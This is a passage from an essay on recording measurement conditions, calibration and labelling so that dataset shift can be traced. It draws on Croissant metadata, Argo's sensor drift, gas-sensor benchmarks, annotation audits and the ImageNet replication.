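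MLCommons' *Croissant RAI Specification* (2024) extends Croissant for responsible AI and brings it closer to a datasheet. Its 20 properties include the start and end of data collection, the source of the raw data, missing values, preprocessing and the labelling procedure. It has no property for the instrument, its settings or its calibration, though a maker can describe them in the general entry on data collection. All the properties except the dates take free text, so software can check that an entry exists but not that it makes sense. The specification's own example, a set of satellite images of land burned by wildfires, contains such a mistake. Its entry for the type of collection gives the number and size of the images instead of a type such as "direct measurement" or "surveys".

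The same burn-scar dataset appears in MLCommons' *GeoCroissant format Specification* (2026), an extension for geographic data, where the measurement is much easier to see. Each pixel covers 30 metres of ground. The images have six spectral bands, and the blue band is centred on 490 nanometres and is 98 nanometres wide. Because these are numbers with units in named fields, a program could compare them with those of a second dataset and warn the user before training if the two sets of "blue" values come from different parts of the spectrum. GeoCroissant also has entries for the observatory and instrument used to observe the Sun.

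Earth observation also has standards for documenting calibration. The 19124 series from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines metadata that providers of remote sensing data can use to describe how they calibrated and validated their data, so that descriptions are consistent across providers. An extension to ISO's general metadata standard for geographic information covers the properties of the measuring systems and the computations that turn their output into data. Other fields that rely on instruments could borrow terms from these standards instead of inventing their own.

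### Matching the format to the dataset

| Format | What it captures about measurement | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Dates, equipment, validation, noise, raw data, all in prose | Almost any dataset, with added questions for instruments |
| Data statement | Background of the people who label language data | Text, usually as part of a datasheet |
| Data card or nutrition label | A brief summary | Comparing many datasets, or teams with little time |
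| Datasheet for machine-learning sensors | Hardware, and performance under changed conditions | A device with a built-in model |
| Croissant 1.1 | File checksums, versions, provenance down to single values | Large, changing or widely shared datasets |
| Croissant with the responsible-AI extension | Collection dates, raw data, processing and labelling, mostly as free text | Public datasets for machine learning |
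| GeoCroissant | Resolution, spectral bands, some instrument names | Satellite and other geographic data |
| ISO 19124 series | Calibration and validation | Remote sensing |

Instrument data is better documented with both a datasheet and a Croissant file than with either alone. The datasheet can record, for example, that the laboratory replaced a sensor in March because the old one had begun to drift. A column in the data can give the sensor and time for every row, and the Croissant file can define that column in a form that software can read. If there is time for only one of the three, the column is probably the most valuable, because users can compare sensors and dates with it even without an explanation. A hundred measurements from a single afternoon hardly need a Croissant file. In a large archive, prose may be impractical for details that differ from file to file.

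Text datasets need less documentation of this kind. Their makers should start from a datasheet, add the questions from data statements, and put most of their effort into recording who wrote the text, when they wrote it, and who labelled it.

### Answers from people and answers from software

Gebru and colleagues did not want software to fill in datasheets. They accept that automation is convenient, but they mainly want dataset makers to reflect carefully, and a program that fills in the form takes away the opportunity. The 2020 draft adds that people who answer by hand get a chance to change how they create the dataset. Gebru and colleagues argue from experience with the form and did not run an experiment comparing makers who did and did not write datasheets. Their argument is strongest for decisions that nobody can reverse later, such as whether to measure gas A a second time.

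MLCommons, which developed Croissant, took nearly the opposite view. It wants the software people already use to create and process a dataset to record those steps automatically, as far as possible. There is a good argument for this too, since a program that logs each processing step as it runs does not miss any, even across hundreds of files. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a program can record the time of a measurement but cannot decide that the measurement needs repeating.

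How well automation works depends on where the program gets its facts, and the simplest source is the dataset's own files. *Croissant Baker* (2026) presents a tool that reads a folder of data and writes the Croissant description on the user's own computer, which matters for hospitals and others that are not allowed to upload their records to a public platform. Its developers tested it on more than 140 datasets, the largest of which, the hospital database MIMIC-IV, has 886 million rows. The output agreed with metadata from the data's producers or from existing standards in 97–100% of cases, which is accurate enough that there is little reason to type such entries by hand. But such a tool can only record what the files contain. Software can retrieve a camera's exposure time if the camera stored it in each image, but it cannot determine a sensor's gain from a column of voltages.

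Language models can also write documentation from tables or papers. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDDG*, had models describe tables of data and evaluated the descriptions by how well they helped people find datasets, how readable they were and how faithful they were to the data. *Less Is More?* (2026) examines which information about a dataset is worth giving to a model for this purpose; according to its subtitle, context can hurt the result. Both works are mainly about helping people find and understand datasets, for which a clear summary matters more than a calibration date.

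In *CroissantMiner*, a closer test for measurement conditions, Arda, Yavuz and colleagues (2026) had models fill in 30 Croissant fields from papers about datasets. For 102 of the papers, 22 people checked the entries written by one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with at least three people rating each entry. They judged the entry fully correct in 83.4% of the 9,595 ratings and found fault with it in the rest.

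Of the ratings that found a fault, 43.0% concerned incomplete entries, 19.5% concerned information in the wrong field, and 9.7% concerned hallucinations, meaning statements without a basis in the paper. Incomplete entries thus account for about 7% of all ratings and hallucinations for about 1.6%. For someone looking for the cause of a shift, an incomplete entry can be as harmful as a hallucination. If a model lists three of four processing steps, the user will look for the cause among those three. The description of preprocessing was among the fields with the most errors and among those on which the human raters agreed least.

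The true error rate may be higher than 16.6%, because the raters saw the model's answer before they looked for their own. Arda and colleagues acknowledge that this may have influenced the raters. When they repeated the exercise on ten papers, starting from another model's answers, the systems ranked in the same order, but the scores shifted in favour of that model.

Arda and colleagues then compared 24 systems on 88 of the papers. Claude Sonnet 4.6, reading the whole paper in one pass, scored highest at 0.709 out of 1, and the weakest system scored 0.391. The scoring gives half credit for near misses in the longer fields, skips fields that the system correctly left empty, and uses another model to judge two-thirds of the fields, so the top score does not mean that 71% of that system's entries were right. On 200 difficult entries, the judge model agreed with the human verdict 71.5% of the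 time and was usually more lenient when it disagreed. Newer models have since been released and may well do better.

Arda and colleagues also found that much of the information is absent from the papers, a problem that better models will not fix. Fewer than a quarter of the 602 papers in their collection gave the period of data collection, one of the most basic measurement conditions. Even a perfect system would leave that field empty for the rest. The case for manual answers looks strong here, since somebody in the laboratory knew the dates and a form would have prompted them to write them down.

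Appel (2025), in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, reviewed the literature and took a middle position. Appel prefers interactive tools, which guide a person through the documentation, to fully automatic ones, which often introduce errors and biases. Appel also argues that poor documentation is better than none. That is probably right for a general description but doubtful for calibration. If the documentation gives a false calibration factor of 1.15, a user will divide correct readings by it and make them wrong, whereas with no factor the user would know that the readings need checking.

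This affects how cautious an automatic system should be. Arda and colleagues tested one design that keeps a long answer only if the system can find a supporting quotation in the paper. It left 14.8% of the documented responsible-AI fields empty, compared with 2.4% for a single pass by the same kind of model, and its overall score was lower (0.624 with Claude Sonnet 4.6). It is worse at completing the form without human help, but it may produce a better draft for the person who ran the instrument. That person can see an empty field and fill it in, but could easily miss a plausible date that is wrong.

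## Recording the instrument, the conditions and the calibration

Laboratories that add their own measurement questions to a datasheet can learn from Argo, an international oceanography programme. Its robotic floats drift through the oceans and measure temperature, pressure and salinity at different depths. According to Wong, Gilson and Cabanes (2023) in *Argo salinity*, the programme produced over two million profiles in 20 years. Crews rarely retrieve a float to recalibrate it, so nearly everything a user can learn about the instrument comes from the data files.

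### Entries in the order of collection

The entry for the instrument gives its model, serial number and the version of its *firmware*, the software built into it. Serial numbers let a user find out whether a change affects every instrument or only some. From 2015, an unusual number of Argo's conductivity sensors, which the floats use to measure salinity, drifted towards high values. Wong and colleagues cite a comparison of five global salinity products, four of which showed a rise after 2015 that probably came from these sensors and not the ocean. According to Eos' *Are rogue Argo floats skewing ocean salinity data products*, the inconsistency among such products tripled between 2015 and 2019.

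One known cause of the drift was a sealing material that deteriorated early in some sensors. Argo (2021) told its users that the drift correlated with particular batches, and that in some batches more than half the sensors had drifted by the end of their second year at sea. Argo also published the serial numbers that its members should not deploy, 10482 to 11252 for the main model. Users need serial numbers to tell the suspect sensors from the good ones, because both can be the same model.

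Instruments of the same design give different readings. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Ready for E-Nose Data?* (2026) uses 640 recordings from five gas-sensing units that were meant to be identical. Their signals differed because the hardware varied and the units collected data on different days, so a user needs each unit's serial number and recording date to investigate a difference.

Firmware matters because an update can suddenly change the readings while the hardware stays the same. Stewart and colleagues point out that connected devices often receive updates after installation, which makes their behaviour harder to track. Argo's *Formats description* has a field for the float's firmware version in every profile, and Argo (2025) lists the sensor's own firmware version among the changes to its manual.

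*AutoML for Multi-Class Anomaly Compensation of Sensor Drift* (2025) reports the instrument settings chosen for the 36-month gas dataset that Warner and colleagues used. A 5-volt supply heated the sensors to 400 °C, and a data acquisition board recorded their resistance 100 times a second. With this information, someone whose sensors run at a different temperature can explain why their readings do not match the dataset's.

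The datasheet should also record the settings of the data logger, the device that stores the readings. Boose and Felix (2011) warn in *Describe the sensor network* that people often forget the processing inside instruments and loggers. If a technician switches a logger from storing one reading a minute to the average of 60 readings, the data will look less noisy even though the air hasn't changed.

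The indoor air dataset in *Low-Cost Sensor Calibration for Indoor Air Quality Monitoring* (Yun, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) is a good model for recording place and surroundings. The researchers placed sensors at five points in a university laboratory, all 0.75 metres above the floor, for six months. They also recorded the state of the door, the number of open windows and the number of people in the room. If the carbon dioxide level suddenly falls, a user can check whether someone had opened a window.

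Sensor position mattered even within one room. Near the entrance, the cheap carbon monoxide sensor averaged 3.7 parts per million (ppm) more than the more expensive sensor beside it. Near the window, the difference was 1.8 ppm. A correction calculated at one spot would therefore be wrong at the other. The sensors took a reading every second, but door and window positions were recorded only every 30 minutes, so a door opened for five minutes may have affected the readings without appearing in the record.

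A user needs the exact time of each measurement to match a change in the readings to an event. Batch numbers are a poor substitute. *Sensor Drift Compensation via Olfactory system and Reservoir Computing* (2026) lists the months in each batch of the 36-month gas dataset. Batch 2 covers months 3, 4, 8, 9 and 10, while batch 5 covers only month 16. Two readings from batch 2 may be more than half a year apart, but a reading from batch 4 and one from batch 5 may be only days apart.

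The record should also state the time zone and how accurate the clock is. If a carbon dioxide sensor's clock runs ten minutes slow, a fall caused by opening a window may appear to come before the window was opened. *Infrastructure requirements for metrological distributed sensor networks* (Koval, Kok and colleagues, 2025) notes that timestamp errors can account for a large part of the total uncertainty when people combine data from several sensors.

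Exact times also give the order of the measurements, but not their batches, so the makers have to say which measurements share a session, a gas cylinder or a preparation. A user who knows the order can check for confounding and for traces of the previous sample. *Drift in a Popular Metal Oxide Sensor Dataset Reveals Limitations* (Dennler, Rastogi and colleagues, 2021) explains that gases can bind to the surface of a metal oxide sensor, a cheap and common type, and alter its later responses. A reading of gas B may depend on whether gas A came before it.

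Recording who operated the instrument helps a user detect differences in technique or judgement. One person may wait 30 seconds for a sensor to settle and another two minutes. At Argo, specialists inspect the data to decide whether a float's sensor has drifted or the ocean has changed. Wong and colleagues link some of the larger corrections before 2010 to the specialists' lack of experience with corrections of that size.

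Failures and gaps come last, because people can only list them once the measurements exist. *Data Quality Characteristics for Improved Metrology in Sensor Networks* (Johansen, Vedurmudi and colleagues, 2025) expresses completeness as the number of readings present divided by the number expected. If a sensor should store 1,440 readings a day but stores 1,224, its data are 85% complete. In Yun and colleagues' dataset, between 82.9% and 89.2% of values were valid, depending on the sensor and its location.

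The reason for a gap matters as much as its length. If a sensor tends to fail on hot days, the remaining data will make the summer look cooler than it was. A sensor can also get stuck and repeat the same value, which leaves no gap. Argo keeps unusable readings in its files and flags them as bad, so users can see how many there are. About 12% of its profiles have salinity data that nobody can correct.

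### The document and the individual rows

A datasheet should record the facts that hold for the whole dataset, while those that vary should be stored with each instance. For example, the *Sensor Data Standards* of the crop-sensing project TERRA-REF distinguishes fixed metadata, such as specifications and calibration certificates, from runtime metadata, which the project stores with the output of each sensor run.

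| Entry | In the document | With every instance |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument | Model, specifications, dates of replacements and updates | Serial number, firmware version |
| Settings | Constant settings and the reasons for them | Any setting that changed |
| Place and surroundings | Plan of the site, accuracy of the thermometer | Position, temperature, humidity |
| Time | Time zone, accuracy of the clock | Date and time |
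| Order and batches | Method of choosing the order | Batch number |
| Operator | Instructions to operators | Operator's code |
| Failures and gaps | Known failures and their causes | Quality flag |
| Calibration | Full calibration records | Number of the record that applies |

A short code in each row can refer to a longer description stored elsewhere. For example, each Argo profile has a mission number that identifies the float's configuration at the time. Makers should also record a fact in each row if it might change later, such as the firmware version. If they add that field only after the first update, the earlier rows may not have it.

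### A calibration record

A calibration record needs a date, the reference standard, the equation with its coefficients, the uncertainty and the date of the next calibration. Suppose that a laboratory exposes a carbon monoxide sensor to air with 0 ppm and 100 ppm of the gas. In January the sensor reads 0.40 V and 1.40 V. Three months later it reads 0.55 V and 1.45 V. If the response is a straight line, the concentration c follows from the voltage V:

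January: c = (V − 0.40) / 0.010

April: c = (V − 0.55) / 0.009

A reading of 1.00 V then means 60 ppm by the January calibration and 50 ppm by the April one. A reader can't detect the problem from a file that contains only "1.00 V" or only "60 ppm". The following entry prevents the error, as long as every row has a date and the original voltage.

| | Record C1 | Record C2 |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 12 January 2026 | 13 April 2026 |
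| Reference standard | Certified cylinders, 0 and 100 ppm in air | The same cylinders |
| Equation | c = (V − 0.40) / 0.010 | c = (V − 0.55) / 0.009 |
| Uncertainty on that date | ±2 ppm | ±2 ppm |
| Next calibration due | 13 April 2026 | 25 May 2026 |

Subtracting a fixed 10 ppm would not correct data converted with the wrong equation. In April, the January equation gives 15 ppm for clean air, 60 ppm for a true 50 ppm and 105 ppm for a true 100 ppm. The error shrinks as the concentration rises because both the baseline and the sensitivity have changed. Two reference concentrations are enough to find both changes only if the response is linear. *Anytime-valid goodness-of-fit test by e-spacings* (2026) applies a logarithm to gas concentrations because gas sensors often respond nonlinearly. A sensor with a nonlinear response needs more than two reference concentrations.

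Users need the calibration dates to interpret readings taken between calibrations. If the laboratory uses the January equation until 12 April and the new one from 13 April, a constant concentration of 50 ppm will appear to drop from 60 to 50 ppm overnight. If the drift was gradual, a user can interpolate. In late February, halfway between the calibrations, the baseline would have been 0.475 V and the sensitivity 0.0095 V per ppm, so 1.00 V would mean about 55 ppm. But if someone dropped the sensor in March, the whole change may have happened that day. A user could tell which happened from daily reference measurements, but not from the two calibrations alone.

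The entry for the reference standard should record what the reference was and how its value was determined. Yun and colleagues classify the sensors in their dataset as "low-cost" or "reference" by market price. A cheap thermometer calibrated against a more expensive one takes on the expensive one's errors. Johansen and colleagues describe a stricter practice, in which a laboratory first calibrates the reference sensor against standards traceable to the International System of Units. Both kinds of dataset can be useful, but the word "reference" alone does not distinguish them.

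Users need the uncertainty to judge whether a change is real. The 10 ppm disagreement between January and April is clear evidence of drift with an uncertainty of ±2 ppm, but would be weak evidence with ±15 ppm. A manufacturer's specification may understate the uncertainty of field data. Argo's salinity sensors have a specified initial accuracy of 0.0035 practical salinity units, but Wong and colleagues put the uncertainty of the programme's salinity data at around 0.01, nearly three times as much.

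The next due date shows whether a reading falls within the period for which the laboratory trusted its calibration. In the example, the error at 50 ppm grew by 10 ppm in three months. If the laboratory can tolerate only 5 ppm of drift, it should recalibrate about every six weeks, which is why record C2 has an earlier due date. Stable standards can go much longer between calibrations. *GMP 11 Calibration Intervals* (2019), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, limits the interval to ten years for weights and measures laboratories unless they have exceptional evidence of stability.

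Argo's files contain most of this record. For each calibrated quantity in a profile, they have fields for the calibration equation, its coefficients, the date and a comment (the manual's example is "The sensor is not stable"). Argo keeps the raw values unaltered and stores the corrected values and their uncertainties in separate fields, so anyone can redo the correction if a calibration turns out to be wrong.

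### Planning the order of measurement

Good records cannot make up for taking measurements in a bad order. In a popular gas benchmark, the gases were measured in separate blocks of time, so drift often indicated which gas was being measured. Dennler and colleagues draw on this case to make four recommendations for people planning new gas datasets.

Their most urgent advice is to measure a reference gas at short intervals, so that users can detect and measure changes in the sensor's response. The first few reference readings deserve extra effort because all later ones are compared with them. NIST (2019) asks laboratories to measure a check standard, its term for such a reference, at least 12 times at the start. If the errors are independent, the average of 12 readings is about 3.5 times as precise as a single reading, and their scatter shows how much variation is normal.

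The reference reading can change even when the instrument has not drifted. NIST's *How are bias and variability controlled?* lists damage to the check standard and a change in procedure among the possible causes of a lasting change. For example, a leaking gas cylinder could look just like a sensor losing sensitivity. The laboratory could tell the two apart by using a second cylinder.

Dennler and colleagues also recommend a pseudorandom order for the gases and for any settings that vary, such as wind speed or heater voltage. A program generates this irregular order from a starting number, and the same number always gives the same order, so the makers can publish the number to let others reproduce it. Because the order is irregular, the choice of gas is unrelated to the time of measurement, so drift adds scatter to the readings of every gas but no longer makes one gas look systematically different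 from another.

The A, B, B, A design described earlier cancels linear drift exactly, while a random order protects against drift of any shape, but only on average. A short random series can still be badly ordered. If a program shuffles four measurements of gas A and four of gas B, there is a 3% chance that all the measurements of one gas will come first, so the makers should check the sequence before they use it.

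Changing the gas after every measurement may take too long, since someone has to flush the chamber each time. Dennler and colleagues recommend instead measuring several batches for each combination of gas and settings. A laboratory might measure gas A in January and April and gas B in February and May. A developer could then train a model on the January and February batches and test it on the April and May batches. A model that had learned the state of the sensor in January instead of the smell of gas A would probably do badly in April. Repeated batches therefore make the test score a better measure of how well the model recognizes the gases, although the sensor still drifts.

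The last recommendation is to measure and publish the surrounding conditions, such as temperature and humidity, together with the exact time, because these conditions can affect the sensor. Some laboratories hold them constant instead. The 36-month gas dataset, for example, was recorded with humidity held at 10%. This removes one source of variation, but a model built on such data has not been trained on measurements from humid air, and the datasheet should state this limitation.

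Dennler and colleagues based this advice on their analysis of one flawed dataset and did not compare datasets collected in different ways. In Yu and colleagues' experiment with the twins, reference samples and a balanced design both helped, which supports part of the advice. How often to measure the reference depends on how fast a sensor drifts, so it is worth measuring the drift in a short trial before the main series.

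### Sensors that cannot return to the laboratory

Cities and factories now use networks of hundreds of cheap sensors. The established way to calibrate a sensor is to take it down, send it to a laboratory and reinstall it. Johansen and colleagues consider this infeasible for many networks because of cost and access. Metrologists are therefore studying *in-situ calibration*, which leaves the sensor in place. In one form, *co-calibration*, neighbouring sensors serve as the reference. In *global calibration*, technicians calibrate a few sensors and apply the resulting equation to similar ones that work under comparable conditions.

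These methods cost less, but they give weaker guarantees. Johansen and colleagues state that a network without a reference sensor has no metrological traceability, because its values can be traced only to other sensors or to a model of the network. If all the neighbours drift in the same direction, comparing them will not reveal the drift. The faulty batches of Argo sensors show that this can happen. A datasheet should therefore name the calibration method and the sensors used as references, not just state that the network "was calibrated".

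Shared errors also affect the uncertainty of averages. Suppose 25 sensors each have an uncertainty of 5 ppm. If their errors are independent, the average has an uncertainty of 1 ppm. But if 3 ppm of each sensor's uncertainty comes from an error they all share, and 4 ppm from its own errors, the uncertainty of the average is about 3.1 ppm. Koval and colleagues warn that people who wrongly assume independence will report uncertainties that are too small. Serial numbers and production batches help a user judge which sensors may share an error.

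*Sensor network metrology* (Tabandeh, Vedurmudi and colleagues, 2025) reports little progress so far in measuring drift across connected sensors, a problem the European project FunSNM is working on. *Reliable and accurate methods for data quality in sensor networks*, a January 2026 report from EURAMET, the association of Europe's metrology institutes, describes the project's results to date. Researchers used data from more than 600 sensor units in Paris and Helsinki to study how shared errors affect uncertainty. In Helsinki, they calibrated temperature, humidity, pressure and particle sensors in place. The project has also published a guide to good practice.

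Argo calibrates its floats without retrieving them. Its specialists compare each float's salinity readings with trusted measurements made nearby, many of them from ships, and look for a difference that persists over many profiles. They need a long series to distinguish sensor drift from a change in the sea, so corrected data usually appear 12 to 18 months after the measurement. Until then, users have only raw or provisionally corrected values, and a code in each file indicates which.

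### Deciding what to log

Logging requires far fewer resources than reference measurements do. A serial number or a timestamp takes up a few bytes, and a thermometer is cheap, but a reference measurement takes as long as any other. The wind tunnel benchmark that Dennler and colleagues examined had 18,000 measurements of 260 seconds each. Adding a reference after every tenth would have taken another 130 hours, plus the time to ventilate the tunnel. That is a substantial amount of time, though modest for a 16-month project.

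A long form has a drawback too, because people stop filling it in carefully. NSW Government's *Data labelling for smart air quality monitoring* (2024) advises that every metadata field should serve a clear purpose tied to the use of the data. This is sensible for fields that someone has to complete by hand, but too strict as a general rule, since the purpose of a field may become clear only years later.

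Some measurement conditions are easy to overlook, such as how Argo's early floats sent their data. The floats' sensors often drifted towards low salinity, and about 28% of profiles from 2001–2002 needed correcting for this. Wong and colleagues attribute most such drift to contamination at the sea surface, where the floats spent 6 to 18 hours at a time sending data by satellite. A new communication system, introduced in 2005, cut this to about half an hour, and the problem declined at roughly the same time.

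Makers cannot log everything, but they can choose entries that help users identify causes of shift the makers did not foresee. The exact time of each measurement is the most useful, because a user can later compare it with weather records, maintenance logs or a list of power cuts. Serial numbers are similarly useful, as the Argo recall showed. Saving the instrument's complete settings file takes no more work than copying out three settings, and a few photographs of the equipment may show details that nobody thought to write down.

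Time and place can also reveal what people were doing. A coworker who knew the team could use Yun and colleagues' entries for doors, windows and the number of occupants to tell when someone had worked late. Koval and colleagues recommend planning how to protect personal data when designing a network, and how to archive, anonymise or delete data when the network closes. Records can identify operators by code instead of name, with the key kept private.

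A dataset's makers can disguise measurement dates by moving them all by the same secret number of days. This preserves the order and intervals, so users can still study drift, but they can no longer match measurements to the weather on a given day. The protection is limited because anyone who can date a single event can work out the offset. Giving only the month protects people better but removes the order of measurements within each month. If the exact times are too sensitive to publish, the makers can store them privately and answer questions from users who suspect dataset shift.

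### A specimen entry

An imaginary laboratory that tested the carbon monoxide sensor from the calibration example might write the following entry and attach records C1 and C2.

| Entry | Answer |
|---|---|
| Instrument | Carbon monoxide sensor, serial number 0417; firmware 2.1, updated to 2.2 on 2 March 2026 |
| Settings | One reading per second; the logger stores the average of each minute |
| Place | Test chamber on a bench, 3 metres from the door |
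| Surroundings | Temperature (19–24 °C) and humidity (35–60%) stored with every row |
| Time | Start of each minute in Universal Time; clock accurate to 1 second |
| Order and batches | Concentrations in pseudorandom order, starting number 417; one batch per day |
| Reference measurements | 50 ppm gas after every tenth measurement; 0.90 V on 12 January, 1.00 V on 13 April |
| Calibration | Records C1 and C2; original voltages kept; interpolate between the two dates and check against the 50 ppm readings |
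| Operator | Code A or B in every row |
| Failures and gaps | No data on 7–9 March because of a power cut |
| Unknown | Whether the firmware update changed the readings; nobody measured the reference gas immediately before and after it |

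## Recording how the labels were made

A label also comes from an instrument, which consists of the people or program that assigned the label, the instructions they followed, and the rule that combined several opinions into one answer. A change in any of these causes annotation shift. Geiger, Cope and colleagues (2021), in *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited*, audited what research papers report about their labels. They point out that researchers who check labels by measuring agreement between annotators treat people as "scientific instruments".

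### Entries for a label

The source of a label is the person or process that assigned it and the evidence used. In a dataset of patients with high blood pressure, a doctor may have diagnosed each patient, or a script may have labelled everyone with a reading above a threshold. The two can disagree about a patient, since a doctor may discount a high reading from someone who was nervous. Knowing the source can also reveal that a label tracks something other than what it names. Geiger and colleagues describe researchers who claimed their model could tell criminals from other people by their faces. The criminals' photographs were prison mugshots and the others came from professional networking profiles, so critics argued that the model had learned to detect smiles.

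The makers should publish the definitions and instructions used for labelling, with a version number and date. Suppose a project lowers its threshold for high systolic blood pressure from 140 to 130 on 1 June. A patient with a reading of 135 would have a different label in July than in May, and the number of cases would jump even if nobody's health had changed. If each row includes the version of the instructions, a user can relabel the older rows.

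The entry for the annotators should say who they were, how the makers chose, trained and paid them, and how many labelled each item. The number per item affects the error rate. If each annotator is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right 90% of the time and a majority of five 94%. Going from five annotators per item to one would therefore raise the share of wrong labels from 6% to 20%, and a model's measured accuracy would fall even if the model had not changed.

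Agreement figures need some explanation. *Percentage agreement* is easy to understand but can be high by chance. If two annotators each mark a random 5% of items as "rare disease", they will agree on 90.5% of items, nearly always because both marked nothing. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. Here both are 0.905, so kappa is 0. *Krippendorff's alpha* is a similar measure that allows for more annotators and missing labels. Such measures can be very low when one answer is much more common than the others, and Geiger and colleagues advise against relying on alpha for their own data for this reason. On one of their questions, 84.2% of the individual answers matched the final one, but alpha was only 0.097. It is safest to publish both kinds of figure. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality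 Management in the Wild* (2023), an audit of papers that introduce text datasets, recorded the name of each agreement measure, its value, and the size of the subset if the makers had not calculated it on all the data. A datasheet should give the same three facts.

How annotators' disagreements are settled can change the label. In the audit by Geiger and colleagues, at least four people read each paper and looked for up to 15 pieces of information. On average, all of them gave the same answer to a question for only 48% of the papers. Readers usually disagreed because some had found a passage that the others had missed. A majority vote would have recorded "no information" whenever only one reader found the passage, so the team discussed each disagreement instead. They also returned to the disputed papers at least a month later.

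Finally, the makers should keep every annotator's label, with the date and a code for the annotator. A user who has only the merged labels cannot recalculate how often the annotators agreed, try another rule for settling disagreements, or find out whether one annotator became stricter over time. Geiger and colleagues published all the labels from their first round alongside the final ones.

An imaginary project on photographs of moles might write:

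| Entry | Answer |
|---|---|
| Source | Dermatologists' judgement of the photograph, "suspicious" or "harmless"; no tissue samples |
| Instructions | Version 1.1, then 1.2 from 4 May 2026; both attached, version number in every row |
| Annotators | Six dermatologists, codes A to F, paid by the hour; each practised on 40 photographs with feedback |
| Labels per photograph | Three until 30 June, two afterwards |
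| Agreement | Pairs agreed on 88% of photographs; Krippendorff's alpha 0.61; all photographs, before disputes were settled |
| Disputes | Majority of three; where two disagreed, dermatologist A decided |
| Individual labels | Separate file, with annotator's code and date |
| Unknown | Whether the annotators could see the patient's age |

A user who finds more moles labeled suspicious in July than in June would know from this table to check dermatologist A's decisions before concluding that the patients had changed.

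### How much papers report

For their audit, Geiger and colleagues searched a bibliographic database for papers from 2013 to 2018 that applied machine learning to classification. They drew a random sample of 200 from the 25,883 results, covering the life sciences, the physical sciences, and the social sciences and humanities. Of the 200 papers, 141 presented a new classifier, and 103 of those appeared to use labels based on human judgement. Of these 103, 58 took all their labels from existing datasets. For the other 45, at least some labels had apparently been made for the study, and the team applied the detailed questions to these papers.

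| Information about the labelling | Papers that gave it, out of 45 |
|---|---|
| Who the annotators were | 26 (58%) |
| Whether they had formal instructions | 23 (51%) |
| How many annotators there were | 16 (36%) |
| Whether several people labelled each item | 14 (31%) |
| How the annotators were compensated | 14 (31%) |
| How the annotators were trained | 7 (16%) |
| A link to the labelled data | 5 (11%) |

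Only six papers stated that more than one person had labelled every item. Five of the six explained how they settled disagreements, and three reported a measure of agreement. On average, a paper answered 47% of the questions that applied to it. Journal articles answered more than conference papers (53% against 31%), perhaps because journal articles are longer.

These figures describe what papers report, and actual practice may have been better. Geiger and colleagues suggest that researchers in fields with well-established methods may follow them without saying so. The sample is also small, so if 7 of 45 papers describe annotator training, the true share among all such papers could be anywhere from about 8% to 29%. Still, a later user has no easy way to tell whether an unreported procedure was followed.

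The audit also cannot show whether documentation has since improved, because its papers appeared before the idea of datasheets had time to spread. The 2023 audit instead covers makers of text datasets, who have more reason to describe their labels than researchers who only apply a method. It rates a paper "subpar" if the paper reports no agreement, validation, manual inspection, error rate or other quality check. It also separates datasets in which people wrote text from those in which they chose labels, because agreement can be calculated only for chosen labels. A datasheet for written text therefore needs to report another kind of check, such as a second person's review.

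### Rebuilding ImageNet's test set

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs sorted into classes such as "goldfish" and "throne", and for years researchers judged image classifiers by their scores on it. Its creators searched the web for candidate photographs, then asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, to select the ones that belonged to a given class. They kept only images with a high *selection frequency*, which is the share of workers who select an image.

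Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated this process to test whether classifiers would do as well on new images. They took photographs from the same website, Flickr, uploaded at about the same time as the originals, and closely followed the original instructions. At least ten workers judged each image, in grids that also contained some original images. The team then chose ten new images per class so that their selection frequencies matched those of the originals. For example, if 40% of the original goldfish images had a frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new ones would come from that range.

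Every classifier did worse on the new set, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best one fell from 83% to 72%. With 10,000 images, chance could account for about one point of the drop. The newest classifiers lost slightly less accuracy than the older ones, but they should have lost the most if researchers had tuned their classifiers to the old test set. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, probably because of small differences in the human labelling.

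They had good evidence that such differences could matter. They made two more test sets from the same pool of photographs, using different rules for selection frequency. All three sets contained correctly labelled images.

| Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original images | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
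| Highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The rule for using the workers' answers thus changed accuracy by 14 points, but it did not explain the drop on the matched set. The original images had an average selection frequency of 0.71 in the same experiment, so the matched images should have been about as easy.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that the small number of workers per image was most of the explanation. Ten answers give only a rough estimate of the share of people who would select an image. If seven out of ten workers selected an image, its true selection frequency could be 0.5 or 0.9, and which is more likely depends on where the image came from.

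Suppose there are only two kinds of photograph, clear ones that 90% of people would select and unclear ones that 50% would select. ImageNet's creators had already removed most unclear images, so let 90% of the original set be clear, compared with 20% of the new pool. A clear image has a 5.7% chance of getting exactly seven votes out of ten, and an unclear one has an 11.7% chance. Among images with seven votes, 82% of those from the original set are clear, compared with 11% of those from the new pool. The true selection frequencies of these two groups average 83% and 54%, although the recorded frequency is 70% for both. Someone who matches the new images to the originals on recorded votes will therefore choose harder images from the new pool without noticing.

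Engstrom and colleagues derive a formula for a simple version of this process. If s is the true selection frequency and n the number of workers per image, the new set has the distribution

p_new(s) = [n / (n + α + β)] p_original(s) + [(α + β) / (n + α + β)] p_pool(s),

where α and β determine the shape of the pool's distribution. With α = β = 2 and ten workers, the result is the same as if 29% of the new images had come from the pool without any filtering. With 40 workers the share falls to 9%. The bias shrinks as n grows but never quite disappears.

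The problem cannot be detected from the votes used for matching. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to sorting coins. If someone flips many fair coins ten times each and keeps those that land heads every time, the kept coins look two-headed based on those flips, and new flips are needed to show that they are fair.

So the team collected new votes from 40 workers per image. The average selection frequency was now 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. The new images scored more than four points lower than the originals, although they had earlier appeared to score two points higher.

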